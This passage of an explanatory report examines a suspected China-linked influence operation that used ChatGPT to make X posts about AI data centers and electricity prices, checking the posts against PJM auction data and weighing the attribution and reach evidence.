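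The study also covers only operations that somebody caught, a limitation that would be hard to avoid. Poor content can get an operation caught, so the study might miss a Chinese campaign that used AI well.

For the data center posts, though, the simpler explanation is probably right. DiResta says mediocre content and a lack of engagement have been typical of most Chinese operations for the past seven years, a period that began well before ChatGPT existed. Bad English was only one of their problems. New accounts also have no followers or reputation, and better writing does little to change that.

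### Why the operators used an American model

Nimmo found it "particularly ironic" that the operators had used American AI to attack the American AI industry. OpenAI said it could not determine why they had done so. The operators could have used Chinese open-weights models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI had reported in February that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasized using such models.

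The operators may have preferred ChatGPT's English or its pictures, but OpenAI offered no evidence for this. Business Insider reported that OpenAI identified the operation because the operators relied in part on ChatGPT. If they had run a Chinese model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no prompts or work reports to examine, and the public would know little about how they made the posts. OpenAI cannot see the work of operators who do this, so its reports don't reliably show how many Chinese influence operations use AI or which models they prefer.

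## Whether the posts' claims about electricity were true

X did not dispute the posts' two main claims, that AI data centers raise household electricity bills and that they strain the grid. The evidence supports both fairly well in the region served by PJM, which held the auction the posts mentioned. There is much less evidence that data centers have noticeably raised household bills nationwide.

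### From PJM's forecast to a household bill

Plants that sell capacity at auction earn that money whether or not they end up running, and utilities pay separately for the electricity itself. The December 2025 auction in the posts worked roughly like this:

1. PJM forecast the highest demand of the year and added a reserve of 20 percent, in case plants failed or the forecast was too low. With that reserve, PJM would expect to run short about once in ten years.
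2. Plant owners offered capacity at a price per megawatt per day. Some large customers also offered to cut their use during shortages.
3. PJM accepted the cheapest offers first. The most expensive offer it needs normally sets the "clearing price", which every accepted plant receives, even one that offered to take far less.
4. The price cap stopped the price at $333.44.
5. PJM charges utilities and other electricity suppliers for their customers' share of peak demand.
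6. Those companies recover the cost from households and businesses through their rates.

Because all accepted plants get the same price, a little extra demand can make all capacity more expensive. Suppose a grid needs 100 megawatts and the highest offer it accepts is $50 per megawatt per day, so it pays $5,000 a day. If it needs 105 megawatts and the last five cost $300 each, it pays $300 for all 105, or $31,500 a day, which is more than six times as much for 5 percent more capacity.

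Something similar happened in PJM. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) lists prices back to 2017/2018, and PJM (2026) announced the latest result in July. The last column shows what 3 kilowatts of peak demand would cost for a year.

| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Total value | Cost of 3 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | $32 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $296 |
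| 2026 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1 billion | $360 |
| 2027 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $365 |
| 2028 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4 billion | $356 |

PJM (2025) noted that the $269.92 price did not apply in the Baltimore and Dominion zones. PJM had also begun to assess plants' reliability more strictly that year, so data centers do not explain the whole jump. PJM estimates that without the cap, the 2027 price would have been $529.80 and the total $9.9 billion higher.

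### What the price means for one household

Suppose a household's air conditioner and other appliances use 3 kilowatts, or 0.003 megawatts, when demand across the whole grid peaks. At the price in the posts, the household's share is 0.003 × $333.44 × 365, or about $365 a year. At the 2024 price, it is 0.003 × $28.92 × 365, or about $32.

The difference is almost $28 a month, but it is that large partly because 2024 had the lowest price in PJM's table. At the 2021 price of $140, the household would have paid about $153, and the increase from there is closer to $18 a month.

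Nearly all of the increase also came before the auction the posts were about. That auction added less than $5 a year for this household, and utilities would not start paying the new price until June 2027. Customers in PJM's region who got high bills in January 2026 were paying a price set in an earlier auction.

Actual bills differ from this calculation, partly because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, which protect their customers from the auction price. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers* explains that local utilities and state commissions decide how much retail prices change and for which customers. Most households pay by the kilowatt-hour, so their bills don't directly reflect how much they use at the peak. Capacity is also only one of the wholesale costs, which make up only part of a bill.

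### How much of the cost comes from data centers

The most direct estimate comes from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets and is funded by fees on their participants. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, the company attributed $6.5 billion of the auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 40 percent, to data centers. If the same share applied to the household above, data centers would account for about $145 of its $365. For the four auctions in the table from 2025 onward, Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $29.4 billion, or 46.2 percent of the cost, to data centers.

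Of the $6.5 billion, about $6.2 billion was for data centers not yet built. PJM has to buy capacity in advance, so customers pay for the demand it forecasts. If developers abandon some of those projects, households will have helped pay for capacity that no one needed. In November 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reported that the monitor and state ratepayer advocates wanted PJM to postpone its December auction until it took data centers out of the forecast.

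SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on AI chips and data centers, blames PJM instead. It attributes most of a 15 percent rise in household bills in the region to the capacity auction, which it considers badly designed and too dependent on PJM's forecasts. SemiAnalysis and the monitor both trace higher costs to the auction and doubt the forecasts, but they differ over whether to blame the data centers or the rules that make everyone else pay for them in advance.

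The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) found that permits, siting and equipment shortages had kept developers from building new power plants in response to high prices. If they could have built plants quickly, the same data centers would have raised prices much less.

Capacity also explains only part of the recent rise in PJM's wholesale costs. The total rose from $76.16 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026, and the electricity itself accounted for about 60 percent of the increase. Utility Dive (2026) reported that, through July 2026, data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour by way of the capacity market, or 9 percent of the wholesale price. A home that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $105 of that annually if the utility passed it all on.

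The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that data centers had also raised the costs of electricity and transmission, which are not included in the 9 percent. Bowring favors a particular remedy, since the monitor wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction. But PJM, which has resisted treating data centers separately, agrees that their demand is growing faster than supply.

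### The evidence that data centers do not raise prices

Tom Pyle and Daniel Simmons of the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market group in Washington, compared all 50 states in *Have Data Centers Driven Up Electricity Prices?* (2026). They found almost no correlation between a state's number of data centers and its electricity price (r = −0.053, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). In 2025, electricity averaged 14.46 cents per kilowatt-hour in the ten states with the most data centers and 14.39 cents in the other states. The paper names no funders, but the institute has in the past received money from ExxonMobil and from foundations connected to the Koch family, whose company refines oil.

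They also found that prices rose less where electricity sales grew faster. From 2015 to 2025, prices rose by an average of 20 percent in the half of states with faster sales growth and 39.4 percent in the other half. They attribute this to the grid's large fixed costs, which a utility can spread over more kilowatt-hours when sales grow.

The logic holds when the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data center buys another 2 billion and needs no new equipment, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. But if the utility has to spend $400 million a year on new plants and lines to serve the data center, the charge rises to 11.7 cents. PJM has recently been much closer to the second situation.

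Pyle and Simmons go too far when they conclude that the data "firmly rejects" the idea that data centers raise electricity prices. From 2021 to 2025, prices rose by 26.5 percent in the ten leading data center states and 21.1 percent elsewhere. With only 50 states, that gap could easily be chance, but it could also reflect a real effect. They also ignored the size of data centers, so a small server building counted the same as a hyperscale campus.

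The relationship between sales and prices is also hard to interpret because high prices can reduce sales, as people conserve power and factories move away. California had the largest drop in sales and a steep rise in prices. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026), by EPRI, a research institute that gets much of its money from electric utilities, attributes the price rise mainly to wildfire costs. EPRI also found a correlation near zero between data center growth and price changes, but cautioned that this was "without controlling for selection". Data center developers look for cheap power, so low prices in the states they choose are weak evidence of how data centers affect prices after they arrive.

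Studies that try to isolate data centers' effect on electricity prices tend to find a small increase. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports a national estimate equal to about $38 a year, at July 2026 prices, for a home that uses 10 megawatt-hours. Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, describes a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania working paper that found a smaller increase of $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households at the utilities it studied, or about $17 a year for the same home. Industrial customers paid $5.40 more per megawatt-hour. But averages can hide hardship. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) covers a study in which poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs.

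USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* finds it unlikely that data centers caused large national increases in residential electricity prices through 2025, but finds some evidence that they raised prices in particular places. Old equipment, natural gas prices, natural disasters and state policy were the main causes of higher prices. USAFacts gets its money from Steve Ballmer, a former chief executive of Microsoft, which runs data centers, but its conclusion fits the academic estimates.

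### How a regional increase can disappear in a comparison of states

Data centers can raise PJM's capacity price even if states with many of them have no higher prices than other states. The $333.44 price applied throughout PJM's region, so a Delaware utility that relied on the auction would pay the same for a megawatt as one in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. If Virginia's data centers raise the price, they raise it in both states, and comparing the two will not show the increase.

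The 50-state comparison also hides the effect because it ends in 2025 and so covers only seven months of the first big increase in capacity prices, which reached utilities that June. The comparison includes the many states outside PJM as well, where wildfires, storms or gas prices can easily outweigh an effect of a few percent.

Virginia is a popular counterexample. E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don't do — to electricity prices* notes that the state's prices stayed fairly flat while demand from AI surged. But until June 2025 the Dominion zone, which includes much of Virginia's data center industry, secured its capacity outside the auction, so Virginia's earlier prices aren't evidence of how the auction affects bills. State analysts concluded in 2024 that Virginia's rates charged data centers fairly for the costs they caused, but warned that the centers' growing demand would probably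 raise costs for all customers.

*Don't Blame the Data Centers* found that, outside California, the arrival of a data center was associated with a $3.44 per megawatt-hour increase in wholesale electricity prices in its grid zone the following year. The paper's explanation is that grid operators must turn to more expensive plants to serve the new load.

New Jersey's experience suggests that wholesale costs may not go straight to households. The state is in PJM and pays its prices, but Tuvel (2026), in *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?*, answered "mostly not yet". The Rutgers policy lab that published the study also paid for it.

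### Whether data centers strain the grid

The claim about strain is easier to support, at least for PJM. PJM missed its reliability target in the December 2025 auction, with a reserve of 14.8 percent instead of 20. PJM (2025) said this was the first time its entire region had fallen short. PJM missed the target again in the next auction, by 6,831 megawatts, about 200 megawatts more than in December.

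Without the demand from data centers, PJM would have had spare capacity for 2027/2028. The monitor calculates that PJM's forecast for that year included 17,071 megawatts of data center demand, more than twice the 7,927 megawatts in the forecast for 2025/2026.

A missed target does not mean blackouts are coming. PJM expected to end up close to its standard for 2027/2028, because it was likely to lower its demand forecast and some plants might postpone retirement. After the second shortfall, it warned of "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk". Most of the strain was also still to come when the accounts posted. PJM's average load in the first seven months of 2026 was only 2.2 percent higher than a year earlier.

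### What the posts simplified and what the cartoons added

The posts' basic argument about PJM was accurate. Data centers made up nearly all of the growth in forecast peak demand, that growth helped keep capacity prices high, and households generally pay part of the cost. The posts explained American electricity bills in general less well, because bills have also risen for many other reasons. They also left out the price cap and the large share of data center demand that existed only in forecasts.

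Some of the images OpenAI found suggested that ordinary people were subsidizing AI. That claim is disputed, and the dispute did not originate with the posts. The monitor wants a separate auction so that data centers "do not impose capacity costs on other customers". But E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by an energy consulting firm, found no evidence so far that utilities were systematically shifting data centers' costs to others. E3 also warned that there were few studies and that many showed only correlation.

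The cartoons went further than the news stories and blamed the greed of data center owners. Money from a capacity auction goes to power plant owners, and data centers are among the customers who pay it. Data center owners do profit from AI, though, and other customers may be covering some of their costs.

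## How X's accounts were matched to OpenAI's, and who ran them

The posts were fairly accurate about PJM, but the Americans who supposedly wrote them, such as Thomas Jackson and Patricia Robinson, probably did not exist. Outsiders have to combine X's announcement with OpenAI's June report to work out who actually wrote them. The two companies almost certainly found parts of the same operation, but they made different claims about who was behind it.

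### Signs of a single operation

The strongest evidence linking X's accounts to OpenAI's is the images they posted. TechSpot noticed that at least two of the images X showed in August had already appeared in OpenAI's report. Two unrelated people could easily make the same complaint about power prices, but ChatGPT would very rarely generate the same cartoon for both. But someone could have copied a cartoon from another account, so a shared image doesn't prove that the same people ran every account that posted it.

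The hashtag #capacityauction also appears in both companies' material. OpenAI listed it among the group's hashtags, and Linvill spotted it in X's screenshots. The match is useful evidence because few unconnected people would tag a post with the name of a wholesale electricity auction, whereas thousands might use #datacenters in a month.

Other similarities add a little support for the match. OpenAI dated the group's work to late 2025 and early 2026, and the posts Linvill recovered are from January. Both companies' examples include links to real news stories about data centers and power. The shared theme is the weakest evidence, because many real Americans were making the same argument.

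Linvill told Business Insider that the posts X and OpenAI had each reported were "very, very clearly connected", according to The Next Web. DiResta was slightly more cautious, writing that OpenAI had exposed "what looks like some of the same exact network". Linvill's view carries more weight because he had recovered some of the posts himself, while DiResta seems to have relied on what others had published. But she was right to say "some", because nobody outside X has seen all 200 accounts.

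### What each company could see

OpenAI had the operators' account details, their prompts, the files they uploaded and the pictures ChatGPT made for them. It could not track a picture after an operator saved it. Its investigators had to search public posts on X for the picture, and they could not see who logged in to the accounts that posted it. That is probably why OpenAI called those accounts only "likely inauthentic".

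X could see internet addresses, login patterns, devices and connections among accounts, but not the instructions behind a post. If 40 accounts with American names all log in from one phone, X can tell that they belong together even if they never interact. But a comment about electricity prices looks much the same in X's records whether a government contractor or a student wrote it.

An investigator with both companies' records could trace a Chinese prompt to the picture it produced, then to the X account that posted the picture, and then to every other account that used the same phone. Neither company could do all of this alone. Combining the records also gives investigators more chances to catch an operator's mistake. Someone who remembers to use a VPN for ChatGPT may forget to use one on X. Some of the accounts Twitter exposed in 2019, for example, had connected directly from mainland China.

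A second company's judgment also reduces the risk of error if the company reaches it independently. Suppose each company wrongly places an operation in China one time in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same operation about one time in a hundred. If X just accepts OpenAI's judgment, the risk remains one in ten.

### Whether X corroborated OpenAI's findings

X made its announcement 11 weeks after OpenAI's report and may well have started from it. Whoever wrote X's post had almost certainly read the report, because the wording is so similar. OpenAI had accused the operators of trying to "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and wider tech policies", and X said the 200 accounts could "manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy".

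If X's staff found the accounts by searching for the cartoons in OpenAI's report, the images were bound to match. The match would still show that both companies were describing the same operation, but not that X had found it independently.

X published no new evidence that the operators were in China, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it confirmed OpenAI's judgment or repeated it. Although X started from OpenAI's report, it could have checked the accounts' logins and devices, and it may have found strong new evidence that way.

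X's suspensions are better evidence, but on a narrower question. The accounts in Linvill's archive had apparently lost access to X in January, about five months before OpenAI published its report. OpenAI also found that X appeared to have suspended all of a set of accounts connected to Tech and Tariffs "independently of our assessment". Those accounts were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. So X probably judged many of these accounts to be fake without OpenAI's help. But platforms routinely suspend new accounts for spam without learning who runs them, so a suspension in January doesn't show that X suspected China then.

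The match also covers only part of what X found. Linvill's search turned up at least 59 of the 200 accounts. OpenAI didn't say how many X accounts it had linked to Data Center Bandwagon, so the other 141 could belong to the same group or to someone else. Neither company has published anything that connects the remaining 199,800 accounts to OpenAI's two groups. X must have had a reason to count them all as one farm, perhaps shared devices or phone numbers. But a bot farm can serve many customers, and the people OpenAI banned could have been only one customer.

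"Corroborated" is therefore a fair word for the claim that the data center accounts were fake, at least for those Linvill found, but too strong for the claim that people in China ran them. X did not address OpenAI's more specific claims about a contractor and its clients.

### Four levels of attribution

People who call an operation "Chinese" may mean that someone ran it from China, that a particular kind of Chinese organization ran it, that a government body paid for it, or that the central government directed it. None of these claims establishes the next. Someone in China can run fake accounts for a casino, a company with government clients may also do other work, and a provincial office can buy propaganda without orders from the central government.

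| Claim | OpenAI on Data Center Bandwagon | OpenAI on Tech and Tariffs | X on the 200 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run from China | Likely | Likely | "Suspected" |
| Type of operator | Likely a team at a private technology company | Possible ties to the public security system, organization unknown | No claim |
| Paid for by a government body | Company likely had provincial-level government clients | No claim | No claim |
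| Directed by the central government | No claim | No claim | No claim |

OpenAI has a good case that the operators of Data Center Bandwagon were in China. They also harassed Chinese dissidents and had ChatGPT polish internal work reports, which an impostor trying to blame China for the data center posts would have little reason to do. Their use of Simplified Chinese and VPNs is weaker evidence, since people in Singapore and Malaysia also write Simplified Chinese and a VPN hides its user's location.

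The claim about a private company is harder to check, because OpenAI didn't name the company or explain how it identified the company. The evidence may have been in the work reports. Chinese agencies publish many of their procurement notices, so researchers could have looked for the company's government contracts if OpenAI had named it.

OpenAI said the company was likely "conducting work for Chinese provincial-level government clients", but it did not say that any of those clients had ordered the posts about data centers. Provincial officials have little obvious interest in Maryland's electricity bills, though they may want to show that they support national policy.

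The operators specifically asked for comments that blamed AI for households' costs, probably because a client, or a manager hoping to please one, wanted that message. The posts could instead have been camouflage. One of the group's work reports, about Facebook, recommended building up new accounts with lifestyle, current-affairs and professional content, and a post about a local power auction might help an account seem American. But an account that only needs to look American can post about football, so this explanation doesn't fit the prompts very well.

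OpenAI had different clues about who ran Tech and Tariffs. The users asked ChatGPT to assess the risk to public opinion from protests, school bullying, crowd movements in Shanghai, incidents involving the police, petitions to the authorities and traffic enforcement. Their vocabulary resembled that of people in China's public security system, which includes the police. They could have worked for a police department or one of its contractors. OpenAI concluded only that the accounts were likely supporting activities "aligned with the interests of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party), a description that could also fit the work of unpaid nationalists.

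### The claim that Beijing directed it

Neither company said that China's central government directed the posts, but OpenAI encouraged readers to think so. It wrote that such themes could help "Beijing gain a strategic advantage in AI development". It also noted that the false claims about ChatGPT users' data followed a party meeting that had made AI a priority for China's next five-year plan. This timing is weak evidence because the party publishes its priorities, so any contractor in China can choose a subject that officials will approve of without an order from Beijing.

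Linvill gave a reason for doubt in June, when he told NPR that the social media bots China controls were not posting much about American data centers and that Chinese state media seemed much more focused on promoting China's own, according to Michigan Public. If Beijing had made the subject a priority, he would probably have found more. He made these comments before he recovered the January posts, but 90 posts are too few to suggest a national campaign.

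Some commentators blamed Beijing anyway. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, correctly reported that OpenAI suspected a company working for provincial governments. But it said that OpenAI had warned of "Beijing" testing narratives against AI infrastructure, when OpenAI had written "PRC-origin influence operators". The brief therefore attributed to the national government what OpenAI suspected a contractor's employees of doing.

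Former congressman Chris Stewart told Deseret News that "China made the decision that they could win this race" by convincing Americans to oppose data centers. Stewart once served on the House Intelligence Committee and may know things that are not public, but neither X nor OpenAI published anything that would support his claim.

Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, reviewed the evidence that Alethea had collected on China, Russia and Iran. Nearly all of it consisted of foreign outlets and accounts translating, reposting or rewriting work by American journalists and researchers, often for audiences outside the United States. Chinese state media, for example, repackaged Wall Street Journal reporting on delays to American data centers. Richards objects that Alethea grouped such articles with fabricated content, which makes foreign meddling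 harder to distinguish from the ordinary circulation of news.

That grouping also makes the fake accounts look more firmly tied to the Chinese state than they are. The state is plainly responsible for articles in its own newspapers, but it publishes those openly. The accounts on X deceived people about who ran them, and the state's part in them is uncertain. When both are treated as one campaign, readers can easily assume that the state was just as plainly responsible for the deception.

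### Whether this was Spamouflage

Neither X nor OpenAI attributed the data center posts to Spamouflage, though it is an obvious suspect. OpenAI mentioned it only as a parallel, citing its attacks on Lynas and two other rare earth companies. Graphika first publicly identified Spamouflage in 2019, and Michigan Public (2024) called it one of the most sprawling networks of fake accounts on the internet. Its accounts have attacked pro-democracy protesters in Hong Kong and praised China's response to COVID-19, and by 2024 some were posing as Trump supporters.

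The data center accounts resembled the China-linked Spamouflage network in some ways. Before an election for the Tibetan exile administration in February 2026, 103 coordinated accounts on X posted AI-generated cartoons mocking candidates, all with the same hashtags, in what Graphika described as part of a Spamouflage campaign. The data center accounts did much the same thing on a different subject. The ChatGPT users behind them also harassed Chinese critics abroad, as Spamouflage has done. Linvill told the Associated Press that the Spamouflage network was "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" and had been more effective at silencing people, in a report carried by ABC News as *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026).

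But anyone can post cartoons with hashtags, and many Chinese operations attack dissidents. Researchers need more than a similar style to identify a network. Graphika's *The #Americans*, published on 30 October 2026 as a sequel to a 2024 report, shows what they look for. It describes three sets of activity on X before the midterm elections, in which some of the accounts posed as American voters:

- An account with 13,700 followers, SpeedySMM, attacked Democratic leaders and criticized immigration policy. Its profile referred to an earlier account that Graphika had linked to Spamouflage and that was no longer on X.
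- Four accounts with a history of Spamouflage activity promoted "Josiah Taylor", a conservative persona with 14,700 followers.
- An account about Philippine culture, with more than 200,000 followers, began posting pro-China and divisive American political content after a silence from 2022 to 2024. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked it or whether its owner had sold it.

Graphika relied heavily on the accounts' earlier activity. Some had attacked Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident, or the Falun Gong spiritual movement before turning to American politics. All three sets also contained full-width punctuation, the extra-wide commas and periods that people often produce when typing English on a Chinese-language keyboard.

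The short-lived accounts Linvill traced had almost no history to examine. If X released the data, researchers could still look for full-width punctuation or for other accounts that promoted the posts.

Graphika's key findings from October concern divisive politics and doubts about American elections. They don't mention data centers, so they don't show who posted about that topic. They do show that pro-China accounts were still posing as Americans on X two months after X's announcement.

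OpenAI found one possible link to a different operation, a Chinese one called "Nine-emdash Line" that it had exposed in October 2025. An X account that had posted a Tech and Tariffs cartoon of Trump also posted images about the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., that Nine-emdash Line accounts had shared earlier. OpenAI said this was not enough to establish a connection. Spamouflage's involvement is also only a possibility, because the evidence for it is no stronger.

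### What the Chinese government said

The Chinese embassy in Washington responded to OpenAI's report in June by objecting to "groundless attacks or smears" and saying that China was trying to make AI benefit everyone, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs*. This appears to be the government's only public response to the data center allegations, since it does not seem to have replied to X's announcement in August. After Graphika's October report, an embassy spokesperson, Liu Chang, told the Associated Press that China "has never and will never interfere in the U.S. elections".

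These statements do little to establish who ran the accounts, because an embassy would probably deny such a charge whether or not it was true. In June the embassy did not dispute any particular finding, and its diplomats may not know what a private company does for a provincial government. Liu's denial was broader but concerned elections, whereas the posts Linvill recovered were about electricity prices.

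## How many people saw the posts

The accounts seem to have reached almost nobody. X published no figures on reach, so the evidence comes from Linvill's check and OpenAI's June report.

### Linvill's check

Linvill searched Clemson's archive for #capacityauction and found 90 posts, all from January. The Next Web describes a campaign that ran for only a few days. Linvill identified at least 59 of the 200 accounts X reported, none of which had any engagement. He told Business Insider that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers" and called the episode a "non-story".

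According to a spreadsheet Linvill gave Business Insider, each account posted two or three times before X suspended it, but 90 posts from 59 accounts is only about 1.5 each. Most likely the accounts also posted without the hashtag, and the spreadsheet counts those posts too. The Next Web had not seen the spreadsheet and does not explain the difference. The difference matters little here because each account posted only a few times either way.

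A more serious limit is that Linvill found fewer than a third of the 200 accounts. The others may have used different hashtags or none. Some may also have lasted longer than the accounts X caught within days, which had little time to gain followers, so his search may have missed the most successful ones. Nothing he found supports TechRadar's headline about "thousands of followers" or the "viral claims" that Berrien described, but only X can say how the remaining accounts did.

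### How many views are possible without a like

Posts with no engagement can still have readers. An earlier Russian campaign gives a rough idea of how many views there are for each interaction. Before the 2016 election, the Internet Research Agency, an organization closely linked to the Russian government, ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) cites Twitter's figures of 288 million views and 1.4 million direct interactions, such as likes, replies and retweets. That is about one interaction for every 206 views.

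If people reacted to the data center posts at the same rate, one reaction per 206 views, the chance that *n* views would produce no reactions is (205/206)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at about 616 views. If real people had viewed the posts much more than 600 times in total, at least one of them would probably have reacted. The actual rate may well have been lower, because a link to a story about a capacity auction is less provocative than most Russian trolling. At a tenth of the rate, the chance of no reactions falls to 5 percent at about 6,000 views.

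This estimate is crude and applies only to the accounts Linvill found. X displays view counts on posts, so the Clemson archive may hold better figures, but The Next Web reports only engagement. Linvill's "no real humans" is probably close to the truth, though a few people may have seen a cartoon.

X's announcement had 3.2 million views when The Next Web checked, more than 500 times the higher estimate. Views include repeat visits, so fewer people than that saw it, but far more Americans must have learned of the posts from the announcement than from the accounts that made them.

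### The Breakout Scale

Nimmo, now at OpenAI, designed the Breakout Scale in 2020 so investigators could compare operations despite the incomplete data they usually have when they discover one. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* summarizes the original paper, and Nimmo later explained the scale with examples in a chapter of *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022).

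The scale depends on how many platforms carry an operation's content and how many communities see it. Platforms include newspapers and broadcasters as well as social media. A community is a group of like-minded people who get their news from the same source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper.

| Category | How far the content spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
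| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots repeat a message and retweet one another, but nobody else retweets them |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the United Kingdom and Venezuela picked up Spamouflage content in late 2020 |
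| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | The Los Angeles Times embedded two tweets by Russian trolls in a 2017 article about Starbucks |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then Britain's opposition leader, unveiled leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens to cause, a policy response or other real-world action | Pakistan summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation called Indian Chronicles had run |

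The categories describe how posts spread rather than how many people see them. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One if its posts circulate only among people who already agree with it. Secondary Infektion was usually in Category Two, although hardly anyone read its forgeries. Nimmo says the scale measures potential impact. In his view, an operation has almost certainly failed if nobody sees it, and may still fail if people do.

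The scale works best for operations that try to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it is less useful for those that build relationships or settle into a community. The paper cites Anthropic, which made the same point in April 2025 after finding that a business had used its Claude model to run fake political personas for clients. Data Center Bandwagon's messages to the YouTuber were an attempt to build a relationship, and an investigator would have had almost nothing to rate until the YouTuber acted on them.

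### What OpenAI said about impact

OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs in Category One because it found activity on only one platform and no evidence of breakout. Most of the posts it identified got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI did not rate Data Center Bandwagon, and its separate page on that group, *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026), doesn't discuss impact.

The June report says OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" for the data center posts, and that neither group seemed to have gained much authentic engagement. A reader could easily take the Category One rating to cover both groups. That rating might be wrong for Data Center Bandwagon, because an operation that posts on several platforms without breaking out belongs in Category Two. OpenAI says the group posted on several platforms, though its data center examples all come from X.

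OpenAI's finding that the posts failed is credible partly because it goes against the company's interest. OpenAI needs data centers, and it would have had a stronger case for building them if the Chinese campaign had succeeded.

Nimmo advises investigators to say where an operation falls on the scale when they publish, because careless reporting can give it the audience it failed to find. X gave no rating. Nimmo also suggests that it may be better to keep watching a Category One or Two operation until its attribution is secure than to expose it at once. But X had little reason to keep watching the accounts Linvill found, because they had been gone since January.

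News outlets showed the cartoons to new audiences but presented them as suspected Chinese propaganda, so the coverage did not make the posts a Category Four operation in any useful sense.

### What the 2022 networks show

DiResta sums up the lesson of years of takedowns as "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact". Her example is the six networks from October 2022, whose 705,864 tweets mostly got no likes. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* (DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, 2022), the original analysis of those networks, also found little engagement overall, though engagement varied enormously between networks.

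| Network | Twitter's technical link | Accounts | Tweets | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10Votes | Iran | 5 | 5,832 | The two main accounts had 5,345 and 2,244 followers |
| EvenPolitics | Iran | 37 | 109,410 | Its website's articles did not seem to spread widely on other platforms |
| Follow Back Resistance | Iran (also Israel) | 16 | 24,579 | 1,359,772 likes; one account had 24,319 followers |
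| Florida Anti-Rubio | China | 3 | 396 | No tweet got more than 78 likes |
| #LeadFromWithin | China | 22 | 255,604 | 486,189 likes; one account had 26,473 followers |
| Pro-China | China | 1,872 | 310,043 | Little engagement with its tweets about elections |

The number of accounts in a network was a poor measure of its audience. Follow Back Resistance had only 16 accounts, but its tweets averaged 55 likes each, while 84 percent of tweets in the collection got none. Its operators posed as American liberals and joined circles of activists who follow one another back and share one another's posts. One persona, "Alicia Smith", had several dozen tweets with more than 5,000 engagements. The most successful tweet across all six networks had 31,303 engagements. Other fake accounts may have produced some of this engagement, but probably not most of it.

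10Votes was less popular, but it reached political candidates and a television station. One of its accounts posed as a progressive advocacy group and endorsed candidates. John Fetterman, then running for the Senate in Pennsylvania, thanked the account in a reply, and a candidate for county commissioner in Texas shared the group's endorsement on Facebook. NBC's Washington station quoted one of the account's tweets in a report on a voting rights event. That quotation appears to meet Nimmo's definition of Category Four, though the account's most popular tweet had only 612 engagements.

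The data center accounts used almost none of the tactics that had worked for these networks. The main 10Votes accounts tweeted for about nine months and talked to people who shared their supposed politics, while the data center accounts Linvill traced posted only a few times each. Many real groups opposed data centers, but nothing published so far suggests that the accounts tried to join them.

### Why researchers track operations that fail

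According to Axios, an OpenAI official told reporters that the company had apparently not seen a China-linked operation use its models in the data center debate before. OpenAI's main argument for taking the campaigns seriously is that the operators were testing messages. But if no one saw the posts, the operators could not have learned which cartoon Americans found convincing, though they may have learned how quickly X suspends new accounts.

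OpenAI also points to the group's plans for long-lasting accounts. A persona with years of ordinary posts is more useful than a new one, but the accounts Linvill traced never built up that kind of history.

A better reason is that operations that usually fail occasionally succeed. Spamouflage posted many videos on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter that drew little attention, but Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one about the pandemic in the United States to 1.7 million followers. Secondary Infektion failed for years until Corbyn used its leak weeks before a general election. Nimmo notes that researchers could expose its role because they had already studied its habits when almost nobody was reading it.

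Moderation can also keep reach low. In 2022 DiResta wrote that networks like the six she had studied stay small "ONLY IF platforms and others continue to do the work of disrupting them", as Business Insider reported. X's early suspensions may have had the same effect on the data center accounts, so their low reach is weak evidence of how many people they would have reached if X had left them alone. Given the hashtags, they might not have reached many people even then.

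### Whether such operations change opinions

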